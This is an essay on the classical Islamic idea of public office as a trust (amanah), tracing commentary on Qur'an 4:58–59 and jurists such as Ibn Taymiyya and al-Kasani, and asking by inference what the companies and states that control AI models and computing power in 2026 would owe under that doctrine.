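# Authority as a trust in Islamic political thought, and those who control AI

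## The idea of office as a trust, and who holds power over AI

In Arabic, an *amanah* is something one person holds in trust for another and must keep safe, then return or use as the owner has a right to expect. The word also means the holder's trustworthiness. Muslim jurists worked out detailed rules of amanah for ordinary property such as money and animals, and several applied the idea to government. In their view, a governor holds his office for other people rather than owning it, and must account for how he uses it. The best-known statement of this view comes from Ibn Taymiyya, a Damascus jurist who died in 1328. He built a treatise on government around Qur'an 4:58, which commands believers to return trusts to those to whom they are due.

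Today a handful of companies and governments control the most powerful AI systems and the machines that run them. If they too hold their power for others, what do they owe, to whom, and who can enforce those duties? The classical jurists had no view on AI, and modern Muslim writers have mostly asked other questions about it. Nearly every application of the trust doctrine to an AI company or a ministry is thus an inference from the old rules, and each step is worth checking.

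### From a neighbour's deposit to a ruler's office

A merchant going on a journey leaves a bag of silver with her neighbour. He may not spend it or lend it out, and he must return it when she comes back and asks for it. If thieves take it although he guarded it properly, he owes her nothing, because he was only doing her a favour. If he spent it, left it lying by an open door, or denied ever having had it, he must make good the loss. His liability depends on whether he was at fault, however large the loss. Jurists call his original position *amanah* (trust), and the liability he incurs by breaking that trust *daman*.

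Authority over a treasury or an army differs from silver left for safekeeping because it is useless unless the holder exercises it. An official is more like the guardian of an orphan, who manages the child's property, spends some of it on the child's upkeep and hands over the rest when the child grows up. Jurists use the same word, *wilaya*, meaning legal authority over the affairs of others, for the power of a guardian, a governor or a ruler. A judge who reviews a guardian's conduct has to decide whether he managed the property for the child's good, which is harder than checking whether any money is missing.

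The comparison is weak on the point that matters most, which is who can hold the ruler to account. The merchant chose her neighbour, knows what she left with him, and can take him to a judge. The orphan can do none of this, but a judge can watch the guardian and replace him. A sultan appoints the judges, so it is unclear who could do the same to him. If rulers answer only to God on the Day of Judgment, a devout ruler may take the trust seriously, but it does not protect subjects from a bad one.

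By inference, AI involves both kinds of case. A patient who lets a company's model read her medical records is much like the merchant with her silver, because she handed over something definite and could ask for it back. Someone who has never used the model, but whose livelihood depends on what its makers decide to build, is closer to the orphan.

### How jurists make Islamic law, and why they disagree

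Jurists, more than legislators, developed Islamic law, or *fiqh*. They start from the Qur'an, then turn to the *hadith*, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, which scholars grade largely by the reliability of the people who passed them on. Where neither settles a question, jurists reason, often by analogy. For example, Ibn Taymiyya held that hashish is like wine and that its users should get the same eighty lashes as wine drinkers. Most Sunni jurists also treat a consensus of scholars as proof. Ibn Taymiyya generally accepted only the consensus of the Prophet's companions, because he thought nobody could verify a later one.

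Four Sunni schools of law survive, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and each accepts the others as legitimate. No pope or supreme court has authority over them all. A judge's ruling settles the case before him, but a *fatwa*, a jurist's answer to a question, does not. Ibn Taymiyya insisted that no judge could impose his view of a disputed general question on people who disagreed, and that the two sides had to argue from evidence. Twelver Shi'a, the largest Shi'i community, have their own collections of hadith, which include the teaching of the imams they regard as the Prophet's rightful successors. They look to senior living jurists for guidance.

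The deposit illustrates this disagreement. Suppose the merchant leaves a horse with his neighbour, who rides it without permission, then regrets this and returns it to his own stable, where it later dies through no fault of his. The Hanafis say that the trust revived when he stopped misusing the horse, so he owes nothing. The Shafi'is say that his breach ended the trust, so he remains liable. Both are valid positions in Islamic law, and the difference would matter to any modern holder of power who misused it and then reformed. Claims about what Islam requires therefore usually need to name the jurist who holds that view.

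Al-Mawardi (d. 1058) is one of the three most important writers on the Islamic theory of government. He was a Shafi'i judge in Baghdad and an envoy for the Abbasid caliphs, who had by then lost most of their real power to military dynasties. His *Ordinances of Government* sets out the offices of an Islamic state, from the caliph down to the market inspector, and some of it describes a caliphate stronger than the one he served.

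Ibn Taymiyya's family fled the Mongols to Damascus when he was a child. He became a Hanbali jurist under the Mamluks, the military rulers of Egypt and Syria, who imprisoned him several times for his opinions. He died in confinement in the citadel of Damascus. The short title of his treatise, *al-Siyasa al-shar'iyya*, means government within the bounds of Islamic law.

Ibn Khaldun (d. 1406) was born in Tunis, served at the courts of North Africa and Granada, where he sometimes joined in plots, and was a Maliki judge in Cairo at the end of his life. In the *Muqaddima*, the introduction to his universal history, he asked why ruling groups win power and then lose it. His work is more useful for understanding how rulers behave than for deciding how they should.

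Ibn Taymiyya is an awkward source. Rashid Rida, a leading reformer in early twentieth-century Cairo, drew on him in his effort to renew Islamic law. The militants who killed President Sadat of Egypt in 1981 also drew on him, particularly his fatwas against Mongol rulers who professed Islam. In his treatise on government, Ibn Taymiyya describes office as a trust, but he also defends amputation for theft and death for highway robbery. Anyone who borrows his account of office has to explain how they treat his defense of these punishments.

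### Who controls powerful AI at the end of 2026

American companies make the strongest AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a general index of capabilities with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short notes from the research group Epoch AI. Chinese makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The best of these models on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

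Open weights fit badly with the idea of a trust. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back from someone who misuses them, and it has nothing left to return. If the deposit rules apply at all (again an inference), the duty would have to cover the decision to publish, and afterwards fall on each person who runs the model.

*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. But owners and users are often different firms. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon.

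The famous laboratories don't use most AI compute either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half between them. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. This could change fast. In the essay's illustration, which is not a forecast, two companies with a joint share of 20% that grew a third faster than the world total would have about 80% within five years. The total also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

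The doctrine of office as a trust starts by identifying who holds power, but power over AI is divided. Anthropic decides how its models behave, while Google and Amazon own most of the machines the models run on and could in principle stop renting them out. A theory of trusteeship for AI would need to cover both the developer and the owners of the machines, probably in different ways.

Governments hold power over AI partly by deciding who may buy chips. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that a new American export status lets G42, the United Arab Emirates' leading AI company, buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure. Saudi Arabia does not have that status yet.

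The Gulf governments also own or back AI companies. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has about $900 billion, set up a company called Humain in May 2025. Humain plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. By comparison, all the kingdom's data centres together had 467 megawatts in early 2026. Humain also has a nearer-term plan with the chipmaker Nvidia for 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It signed $667 million of financing deals in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

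G42 leads a consortium with American partners for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The project broke ground on its first gigawatt in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). War has since disrupted the plan, and six people told Reuters that the Emirates were quietly revising it (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Hancock reports that G42, which is backed by the state fund Mubadala, has also held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

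The doctrine applies most easily to these state-backed companies, because public money pays for much of what they do and Ibn Taymiyya counted public wealth among the things a ruler holds in trust. Extending his view from a ruler's treasury to Humain is still an inference, though a small one. A stock market listing may bring a different kind of accounting. Humain's chief executive wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and an adviser whom Hancock quotes includes "audited disclosure" among the benefits of a listing. Any Saudi could then read the accounts, but would still need somewhere to take a complaint about them.

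### What Muslim writers on AI have made of amanah

On the whole, Muslim writers on AI treat amanah as a virtue that people who build and use AI should have. They don't usually use it against the powerful, though one might expect them to if it can limit rulers.

The closest study of the word amanah is *Merekonstruksi Etika Kecerdasan Buatan Melalui Nilai Ihsan dan Amanah dalam al-Quran* (Abu Bakar, Hussin and colleagues, 2025), a Malay-language article in the journal *Quranica* that also covers *ihsan*, or excellence. It collects six verses that contain the word and draws five themes from them: human responsibility, government and administration, the ban on betrayal, the character of a believer, and honest dealing in transactions. Governance gets only one short paragraph, which connects 4:58 with political leadership and technocratic power, and concludes that data and algorithmic decisions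 need suitable people to manage them openly and fairly.

Abu Bakar and colleagues assign duties to engineers, system developers and policymakers, who should protect privacy, avoid biased data and keep machine decisions from oppressing anyone. They also conclude that exploiting personal information for profit without permission is a betrayal of trust, a conclusion that applies to companies. But the accountability they describe is to God, in the hereafter. They propose no court to hear complaints, no inspector and no way to remove whoever holds the trust. They mention daman only as a general responsibility for how people use technology, and leave out the deposit rule under which a holder at fault has to pay.

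Other recent work also treats amanah as a virtue, or doesn't use it. Kannike and Fahm, in *Exploring The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from An Islamic Ethical Perspective*, base their argument on the oneness of God, the objectives of Islamic law, excellence and justice. Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*, cite amanah and truthfulness as values that can help prevent the abuse of faked video and audio. *Shura*, the consultation that jurists discuss as a practice of rulers, has been treated similarly. Hamdy writes in an opinion piece, *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, that it "ensures inclusive design". These few works can't establish what the whole literature does, and a 2026 paper from the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, also bears on what private AI companies owe. It is reasonable to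 start with virtue, since inspectors can't watch every engineer, but a virtue gives the people affected by an engineer's work nothing to enforce.

The nearest thing to an official Muslim position on AI is the Riyadh Charter on AI in the Islamic World. ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture, drew it up and announced it in Riyadh in September 2024. All 53 member states approved it, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). In December 2025, ICESCO signed an agreement with the Saudi Data and AI Authority to put it into practice (ICESCO, 2025).

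ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) does address power. According to the organisation's own summary, developers and users should have virtues such as wisdom and reliability, while institutions have separate principles to follow: human control over AI, accountability for its effects, and mechanisms for redress and compensation. AI should also not end up "concentrated in the hands of a privileged few". The summary does not call any of these principles amanah, though the merchant whose silver went missing would want redress and compensation.

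The summary of the governance principles names no body that could order a member state to pay. That omission matters because the Saudi state helped to finish the charter, through its data authority, and also owns Humain, through its investment fund. Hamdy sees this pairing as a strength, calling the charter the "foundation" of Saudi leadership in AI ethics and Humain the "engine". A jurist who modelled office on the deposit would want to know who outside the Saudi state could hold Humain's owner to account.

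## How the Qur'an's command to return trusts came to bind rulers

Ibn Taymiyya built his theory of government on two consecutive verses of the Qur'an. In 4:58, God commands people to return trusts to those entitled to them, and to judge fairly when they judge between others. In 4:59, God tells believers to obey God, and to obey the Messenger (Muhammad) and *uli al-amr*, "those in authority" among them. If they disagree about anything, they are to refer it to God and the Messenger.

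Neither verse mentions a government, a treasury or an office. The trusts could be bags of silver, and the people in authority could be anyone from a general to a scholar. Commentators gave the verses more specific meanings over several centuries, and they often disagreed. Anyone who wants to hold a modern ruler or company to these verses has to distinguish the text from these later interpretations.

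### The key of the Kaaba

Commentators usually connect 4:58 with the conquest of Mecca in 630, when Muhammad returned to his home city leading an army. The clan of Abd al-Dar had looked after the Kaaba, the city's shrine, for generations, and Uthman ibn Talha (not the later caliph Uthman) kept its key. Muhammad took the key from him, went inside, and came out reciting 4:58, then called Uthman over and gave the key back. Ibn Kathir (d. 1373), whose commentary appears in abridged English in Alim's *Surah 4. An-Nisaa' Ayah 58*, adds that the future caliph Umar had never heard Muhammad recite the verse before.

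The details vary a great deal. In *Hz. Muhammed'in Ehliyet ve Liyakat Merkezli Görevlendirmeleri*, the Turkish historian Yılmaz (2018) compared the accounts in histories, hadith collections and commentaries. In one hadith, Uthman has to get the key from his mother, who gives it up only when he threatens her with his sword. In the commentary of Muqatil (d. 767), the Prophet's uncle Abbas, who already had charge of the pilgrims' water, asks for the key as well. The biographer Ibn Ishaq has the Prophet's cousin Ali make the request for their clan. Al-Maturidi (d. 944) wrote that Muhammad gave the key to Abbas, then took it back when the verse was revealed.

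In the most dramatic version, told by al-Wahidi (d. 1076), Uthman locks the Kaaba and refuses to hand over the key, saying he would have given it up had he known that Muhammad was God's messenger. Ali takes it by force. After the verse is revealed, Ali returns the key, and Uthman is so moved that he becomes a Muslim. This version still circulates. A footnote in Tarteel's *Translation for 4:58* calls Uthman the "non-Muslim keeper" and says that Ali took the key by force.

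Yılmaz argues that this can't be right. He checked about fifteen histories and biographical dictionaries, and all but one, which gives no date, put Uthman's conversion before the conquest. Many name the month, about seven months before the conquest, when Uthman travelled to Medina with the general Khalid ibn al-Walid. Ibn Kathir thought that some commentators had confused Uthman with an uncle of almost the same name, who died fighting against the Muslims.

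Yılmaz also argues that the Prophet would not have given such a post to a non-Muslim, because Qur'an 9:18 reserves the upkeep of mosques for believers. This argument is much weaker, since it infers what Muhammad did from what he ought to have done, but the dates are enough without it. Uthman's religion matters because the story is a precedent for leaving a public post with someone of another religion only if he was still a pagan at the time.

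In most versions, a relative of the Prophet asks for the key and does not get to keep it. Yılmaz concludes that rulers should appoint people for their competence and not for their kinship. The story supports a rule against rulers favoring their own relatives, but not one about competence, because nobody compared Uthman with other candidates. His clan held the key by inheritance, and in several versions Muhammad tells them that it is theirs for good and that only an oppressor would take it away.

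### From one key to every trust

Ibn Kathir accepted the story of the key as the well-known occasion of the verse, but he held that the command applies generally. He quoted the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas, who said that it was for the righteous and the wicked alike. Commentators often hold that the occasion of a verse helps to explain it without limiting it. The plural "trusts" also supports the general reading, since the story involves only one key.

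Ibn Kathir counts among the trusts what people owe God, such as prayer, fasting and vows, and whatever they leave with one another, even if nobody wrote it down. He says that anyone who keeps back a trust in this life will have to give it up on the Day of Resurrection, when even the hornless sheep will get justice from the horned one.

The command to return trusts covers everyone, but al-Tabari (d. 923), whose commentary is among the most authoritative in Sunni Islam, applied it to rulers specifically. Bori (2016) points out in *One or Two Versions of al-Siyāsa al-sharʿiyya of Ibn Taymiyya?* that he first gave another interpretation, then addressed the men in charge of Muslims' affairs directly, telling them that God orders them to return what their flock entrusted to them. In her reading, he was thinking mainly of property, so a ruler's duty was essentially not to mismanage his subjects'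 money. Yılmaz finds more duties in the same commentary, including a duty to give public work to people who are fit for it.

Other commentators connected the verse less closely with rulers. Al-Razi (d. 1210) was about as authoritative as al-Tabari, but Bori finds no such direct link in his commentary between rulers' duties and subjects' rights. In Yılmaz's summary, al-Qurtubi (d. 1273) told the story of the key with Uthman and his cousin Shayba as pagans who both got it back. Ibn Kathir quoted three early scholars who said that 4:58 was about those in authority, but he placed their statements under the command to judge fairly and explained that they meant people who judge between others. By itself, this reading would bind a ruler when he hears a case, but not when he manages his treasury.

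### Duty before obedience

Earlier writers on politics usually started from verse 4:59, which put the subjects' duty to obey first. Al-Mawardi used the verse in his *Ordinances of Government* to show that Muslims must have a leader, and Ibn Jama'a, a chief judge in Ibn Taymiyya's time, relied on it too.

Ibn Taymiyya started one verse earlier, with 4:58. He wrote that this verse concerns rulers, giving this as the view of "the scholars", and that 4:59 concerns their subjects. Rulers must return trusts and judge fairly, which he considered the essence of just government. The duty to obey comes afterwards, in 4:59, and Bori takes him to mean that subjects owe obedience as long as the ruler fulfils these duties.

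The treatise follows the order of the verse. Its first part, on trusts, has four chapters on public offices and five on public wealth. The rest deals with fair judgment, covering the rights of God, including the fixed punishments, and the rights of individuals. The chapters on offices extend the idea of a trust well beyond the property that al-Tabari stressed. If an office is a trust, a ruler can betray it without stealing money, for instance by making an incompetent cousin a governor.

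The idea that a ruler's duty comes before his subjects' obedience is older than Ibn Taymiyya. Al-Tha'labi (d. 1035) quoted a saying of Ali, the fourth caliph, that a leader must govern by what God has revealed and deliver the trust, and that if he does so his subjects must listen and obey. The saying appears in *Who Are Those in Authority?* (Sirry, 2021), a study of six centuries of commentary on 4:59. Ibn Taymiyya's contribution was to organise a whole book on government around this order. Putting the ruler's duty first does not settle what subjects may do when he fails in it, and some well-known hadith require them to put up with a good deal.

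### Who "those in authority" are

Early commentators disagreed about who the *uli al-amr* were, whom the verse commands Muslims to obey. Mujahid (d. 722), one of the earliest, thought they were people with an understanding of religion and reason. Others thought they were military commanders and told a story about Khalid ibn al-Walid. When Khalid led a raid, everyone fled from his army except one man, who had become a Muslim. Ammar, a soldier under Khalid, promised the man protection, but Khalid took the man prisoner anyway and seized his property. Ammar and Khalid took their quarrel to the Prophet, who upheld the promise but told Ammar never to make another without his commander's permission. Muqatil concluded that the verse requires obedience to commanders whom the Prophet appointed.

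Al-Tabari sorted the opinions he had collected into four groups, which identified the *uli al-amr* as commanders or rulers, scholars, the Prophet's companions, or only the first two caliphs, Abu Bakr and Umar. He chose commanders and political rulers, because in several hadith the Prophet told people to obey their leaders, except when a leader ordered them to do wrong. Al-Tha'labi preserved a saying from the scholars' side that kings rule the people and scholars rule the kings.

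The answer also depended on the kind of book. In his commentary on the Qur'an, al-Mawardi listed four opinions and didn't choose between them, but in his *Ordinances* he took the phrase to mean political leaders. More generally, Sirry finds that jurists writing about law tended to favour scholars, while political theorists favoured rulers and commentators kept the question open until at least the twelfth century.

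Asma Afsaruddin, an American scholar of Islam, put more weight on change over time. According to Zamani and Rezaei Esfahani (2022), in *A Critical Analysis of Asma Afsaruddin’s paper on Ulu al-Amr*, she argued in a 2006 encyclopedia entry that later political treatises and commentaries came to favour the meaning "rulers". Sirry's study ends around 1200, so both could be right about their own periods. But al-Tabari chose "rulers" in the early tenth century, so that reading was hardly a late invention. Afsaruddin also rejected a report that traces the meaning "sultans" to a companion of the Prophet, arguing that Muslims had no kingdom when the Prophet died. Her critics, who reject the report for other reasons, reply that having no king then doesn't mean Muslims need not obey one later.

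The argument continued into the twentieth century. *Obedience to 'Political Authority' (Ulū Al-Amr)* (Dar, 2022) compares two Pakistani commentators. Muhammad Shafi', a former chief mufti of a famous seminary, emphasised obedience to jurists. Abul A'la Mawdudi, who founded a religious party that wanted an Islamic state, read 4:59 as the first clause of that state's constitution. Each man seems to have read the verse as giving authority to people like himself.

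### The Shi'i reading

Twelver Shi'a hold that *uli al-amr* are their twelve Imams, beginning with Ali, and that these Imams are infallible. The twentieth-century commentator Tabataba'i, in *Who Are The Ulu'l-Amr?*, argued for this from the wording of 4:59, where God orders believers to obey those in authority and adds no condition. Elsewhere, God tells people to be good to their parents but makes an explicit exception for parents who press them to worship other gods. Obeying a ruler matters far more than obeying a parent, so God would surely have added an exception if rulers could go wrong. A single "obey" also covers both the Messenger and those in authority, and the Messenger cannot order a sin. Those in authority must therefore be infallible too, and people can recognise infallible leaders only if God or the Prophet identifies them.

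The usual Sunni answer is that the exception comes from outside the verse, from the Prophet's saying that nobody should obey a creature in disobedience to the Creator. On this view, people can live with a ruler's honest mistakes for the sake of unity. Tabataba'i accepted the hadith but denied that it shows what 4:59 means. Some Sunnis answered instead that the community's leading men are protected from error when they agree. Tabataba'i replied that if each of them can be wrong, so can all of them together, and that Islamic history is full of their mistakes.

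His argument is tidy, but much of it depends on what the text doesn't say. Many general commands have unstated exceptions, and the hadith about disobeying the Creator plausibly supplies one here. The single "obey" could also support the opposite reading. The word isn't repeated for those in authority, perhaps because they have no claim to obedience apart from God's and the Messenger's.

Early Shi'i commentators varied more than this suggests. Sirry cites a report in which Ja'far al-Sadiq, the sixth Imam, says that *uli al-amr* are people of understanding and knowledge. Al-Sadiq adds that this applies specially to "us", which could mean the Imams or Shi'i scholars.

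Twelvers believe that the last Imam has been in hiding since the ninth century, so no ruler in office today is one of *uli al-amr*, and none can demand obedience by citing 4:59 alone. Ayatollah Makarim Shirazi, whom Zamani and Rezaei Esfahani quote, says that people must, under certain conditions, obey those whom the Imams appoint, but only as the Imams' representatives.

### Where quarrels go

The last part of 4:59 limits obedience even for readers who think that *uli al-amr* (those in authority) are ordinary rulers. It tells believers to refer their disputes to God and the Messenger, which early commentators took to mean the Qur'an and, after the Prophet's death, his recorded example. The verse commands obedience to those in authority but doesn't tell believers to refer disputes to them. A ruler in a dispute with his subjects is therefore a party to the case, and both sides have to argue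 from a law that he didn't make.

Tabataba'i read this part more narrowly. He argued that because believers have a duty to obey those in authority, the quarrel can only be among the believers themselves, and that it concerns only religious law, not executive orders such as a decision to go to war. But the story of Khalid and Ammar, if true, counts against him, because a soldier quarrelled with his commander over an order in the field, they took the dispute to the Messenger, and the commander lost. The Shi'i commentator al-Tusi (d. 1067) challenged this kind of evidence when discussing the other verse that mentions *uli al-amr*, objecting that Sunnis could not authenticate their reports about expeditions.

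Even on Tabataba'i's reading, those in authority can't make or repeal religious law. Both sides thus agree that some law stands above the ruler. But someone has to decide what the Qur'an and the Prophet's example require in a particular case, and if the ruler appoints that person, the law may do little to restrain the ruler.

### To whom the trust is due

In Arabic, 4:58 tells people to return trusts to their *ahl*, roughly the people the trusts belong with. Translators have to choose one sense of the word. On QuranHadits, which sets translations side by side, Ahmed Ali has "to the owners" and Mawdudi has "to those worthy of them". "Owners" works for money, but "worthy" works better for offices, because a ruler can't hand a governorship back to a whole province but can give it to someone fit to govern. Ibn Taymiyya needed both meanings because he counted both wealth and offices as trusts.

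There is evidence both that the trust is owed to God and that it is owed to the people the ruler governs. In Muqatil's version of the story, Muhammad gives the key back to Uthman as "God's trust", and Ibn Kathir counted prayer and fasting among the trusts. But al-Tabari told rulers to return what their subjects had entrusted to them, which makes the subjects the depositors.

If rulers owe the trust only to their subjects, a grateful or frightened people could release them from it, just as the merchant could let the neighbour keep her silver. If they owe it only to God, subjects have no standing to complain, and a ruler can claim to be God's steward while ignoring them. It makes more sense to say that he owes the trust to both, since the money has to reach the people entitled to it and he answers to God for whether it does. Ibn Kathir's broad list of trusts supports this view. The text alone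 does not settle the matter, because God gives the command without saying who the *ahl* are. Whether the ruler is also his subjects' agent, whom they could dismiss, is a further question.

### A holder of power whom nobody appointed

Applying these verses to an AI company is an inference from the commentaries.

Suppose a woman founds a company that builds one of the strongest AI models in the world. Nobody appointed her. Al-Tabari's warning to rulers doesn't obviously apply to her, since it concerns what subjects have entrusted to their ruler, and she can say that her staff built the model and her investors paid for it.

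On Ibn Kathir's reading, the command to return trusts binds everyone, including her. If hospitals give her company patients' records, or customers give it their private code, she holds those things in trust whether or not she has an office. The command to judge fairly may also apply to her, since it covers "when you judge between people" with no mention of an appointment. If her model decides which of two sellers wins a dispute on a shopping site, someone is judging between people. This is more of a stretch, however, because the early scholars Ibn Kathir quoted were thinking of people in authority.

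The hardest case is material that nobody handed over, such as books that a company copied without permission to train its model. Al-Wahidi's version of the story of the key would help, since Ali takes the key by force and God still calls it a trust, but Yılmaz gives good reason to doubt that version. Jurists have separate rules for property taken without consent, and those would be a better place to start.

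Even on the reading most favourable to her, 4:59 would not give the founder a right to obedience on her own. That reading comes from *al-Manar*, the commentary Rashid Rida published in Cairo. As Tabataba'i reports it, the verse's *uli al-amr* are the leading people whom the community trusts, including scholars, generals, leaders of commerce and industry, trade unionists and newspaper editors. An AI executive could belong to such a group, but the group holds its authority collectively, so she could not give orders alone. If Ibn Taymiyya was right about the order of the duties in these verses, she would also have to return what she holds in trust before she could ask anyone to defer to her.

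## Rulers as agents and not owners of public power

A girl inherits a date grove and some money from her father, and her uncle becomes her guardian. He can sell the dates, pay a watchman and buy her food and clothes, but he can't use her money to settle his own debts. Under Qur'an 4:6, a well-off guardian is to take nothing from an orphan's property, and a poor one may take what is fair. Once the girl is old enough and shows sound judgment, her uncle must hand over the rest in front of witnesses.

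Fadel (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in Classical Islamic Law Systems*, treats the orphan as the model case of Islamic fiduciary law, which governs people who manage the affairs of others. Early jurists extended this model to agents, business partners and public officials.

An orphan doesn't choose her guardian and can't dismiss him, but a merchant who sends an agent to Basra to buy cloth can do both. A ruler who is like a guardian owes his subjects care but doesn't get his power from them, as he would if he were like an agent.

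### Why a judge outlasts the caliph who appointed him

The Hanafi jurist al-Kasani (d. 1191) took the second view when explaining why judges legally stayed in office after the caliph who appointed them died. An agent's power ordinarily ends when the person he works for dies, so if the merchant dies, her agent in Basra has to stop buying. If the same rule had applied to judges, every judge in the empire would have lost his post when the caliph died.

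Fadel, in *Nature, Revelation and the State* (2016), translates al-Kasani's explanation of why a judge stays in office after the caliph who appointed him dies. The judge acts with the authority of the Muslims and in their interest, not the caliph's. The caliph was only their messenger in appointing him, and the Muslims as a body outlive the caliph. For the same reason, the caliph isn't personally liable for what he does on their behalf, just as a man who delivers someone else's offer for a house doesn't have to pay for it.

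Al-Kasani argued that when a living caliph dismisses a judge, the dismissal is the community's act too, although it looks like an employer's power. In his view, the community has authorised the caliph to replace one official with another because its welfare depends on his being able to do so.

The community in this argument authorises things only in theory. It never meets or votes, and the passage offers no way for it to dismiss the caliph himself. Still, al-Kasani's reasoning counts against an older Western account of Islamic government. According to Fadel's *State and Sharia* (2014), the legal historian Émile Tyan argued that Muslim jurists regarded every lesser official as the ruler's personal delegate. Such delegates would have lost their posts when the ruler died.

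Suppose a prince appoints the head of a state AI company. Al-Kasani's reasoning implies that she works for the public, not for the prince. If she has lawfully promised a university a year of computing time, the promise stands even if the prince dies the next day.

### What an official can do in the public's name

If a merchant asks her agent to buy cloth and the agent buys a camel, she doesn't have to pay for the camel. Fadel applies this principle to rulers. Nobody can validly appoint an agent to do something unlawful, so the Muslims can't have authorised their caliph to break the law. When he breaks it anyway, he acts as a private person, even though he commands soldiers, and his act has no legal force as an act of the community.

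Two rules from ordinary law support this reading. The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi (d. 1096) held that if a ruler transfers public property to a private person in a way that harms the public, any member of the public may challenge the transfer in court. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) held that an official who executes a man he knows to be innocent is liable to the man's family, even if a superior ordered the execution.

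The same reasoning makes lawful orders binding even when they are unpopular. Many jurists thought price controls violated merchants' property rights, though some allowed them when the public needed them. Once a ruler imposed controls on the terms set by the jurists who allowed them, a merchant who disagreed had to obey, because selling at a lower price is not a sin. If the analogy holds, a company that thinks a government's AI rules are foolish would also have to obey them.

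I would expect the families of victims to like this theory less than taxpayers do.

If an unlawful killing by an official was never the community's act, the community has a reason not to pay for it from its treasury, and the victim's family has a claim only against the official, who may own nothing. Fadel argues elsewhere that agency also explains sovereign immunity in Islamic public law, which protects the state from certain claims. This immunity may narrow the family's options further.

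The theory is also partly Fadel's reconstruction from rules about judges, property and killing. He calls it the dominant Sunni view but not the only one. Western scholars of the mid-twentieth century reached a gloomier conclusion, largely from what jurists wrote about how rulers gain power. Hamilton Gibb thought that Ibn Jama'a had abandoned the law altogether by accepting rulers who had seized power. Both readings could be right, since a jurist can accept that a usurper rules and still deny that his unlawful orders are valid.

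### Rule by the most virtuous

The Kharijites had fought for Ali but left his camp when he agreed to submit his dispute with Mu'awiya, the governor of Syria, to arbitration. They believed Ali had put human judgment in place of God's. They held that any Muslim could lead, whatever his family, provided he was the most virtuous, and that the community had a duty to overthrow him if he later broke God's law.

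Shi'a looked to the Prophet's family instead. Twelvers accepted only their infallible Imams, who succeeded by appointment, usually from father to son. The Zaydis, another Shi'i branch, accepted any male descendant of the Prophet who had the necessary learning and could win a state of his own. They also thought the community could manage for a time without an imam by keeping to the law.

Sunni jurists settled for a ruler who was good enough. The Shafi'i jurist Ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1262) wrote that no one is by nature more entitled to obedience than anyone else. A theory under which ordinary people can rule needs detailed rules for what happens when they make mistakes or steal. The Kharijites' cruder remedy was to remove the ruler.

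By inference, a founder who says she should control the strongest AI because she is the most careful person in the field is arguing more like a Kharijite than a Sunni jurist. Even if she is right about herself, Sunni theory would require limits on what she may do and a remedy if she exceeds them.

### Public money as the second trust

Public wealth was the second of Ibn Taymiyya's trusts. He wrote that men in authority are "agents, representatives and trustees, not owners" of it, and must not behave like kings, who give to those they love and refuse those they hate. He quoted the Prophet as saying that he neither gave nor refused wealth, but only distributed it as God had ordered.

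According to Bori, he divided revenue into three kinds. Soldiers shared most of the spoils of war. Alms went to eight groups, including the poor, debtors and travellers. Everything else, from taxes on foreign merchants to estates without heirs, was *fay'*, a term that had come to mean public revenue in general. A ruler had the most discretion over this third kind.

Ibn Taymiyya held that *fay'* should be spent according to need and public utility. Soldiers, judges and others who worked for the public came first, then works such as bridges and canals, and then the needy. Some scholars thought the needy should live on alms alone, but he cited the practice of the caliph Umar to show they were entitled to a share of *fay'* as well. He ruled out payments based on personal ties.

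In one large exception, a ruler could, and sometimes had to, give money to influential people to win them over to Islam or keep them loyal. Ibn Taymiyya even allowed payments to the leaders of dangerous brigand gangs to make them cooperate. He knew such grants could corrupt, and he made their legitimacy depend on the giver's intention. That is a weak safeguard, because only the giver knows what he intended. A minister who lets a powerful family's firm use a state computing cluster cheaply could always say he was buying loyalty for the public's sake.

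Officials must not demand gifts from the public or ask for a reward for doing their jobs. A just ruler makes them give back what they took. If nobody can find the original owner, the money goes to the common good, such as paying soldiers or equipping the frontier.

This last rule might help with AI models trained on other people's work, because developers often can't trace every owner. By inference, a state that profited from such a model would have to pay the known owners first and spend the rest on the public. But the treasury keeps more money when owners aren't found, which gives officials a reason not to search thoroughly.

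It isn't known whether any ruler read this advice. Ibn Taymiyya probably wrote it during the third reign of Sultan al-Nasir (1310–1341), when people bought government posts and the sultan secured loyalty with lavish grants. Bori concludes that if the sultan or his circle read it, it had almost no effect on his finances.

### When a trustee has to pay

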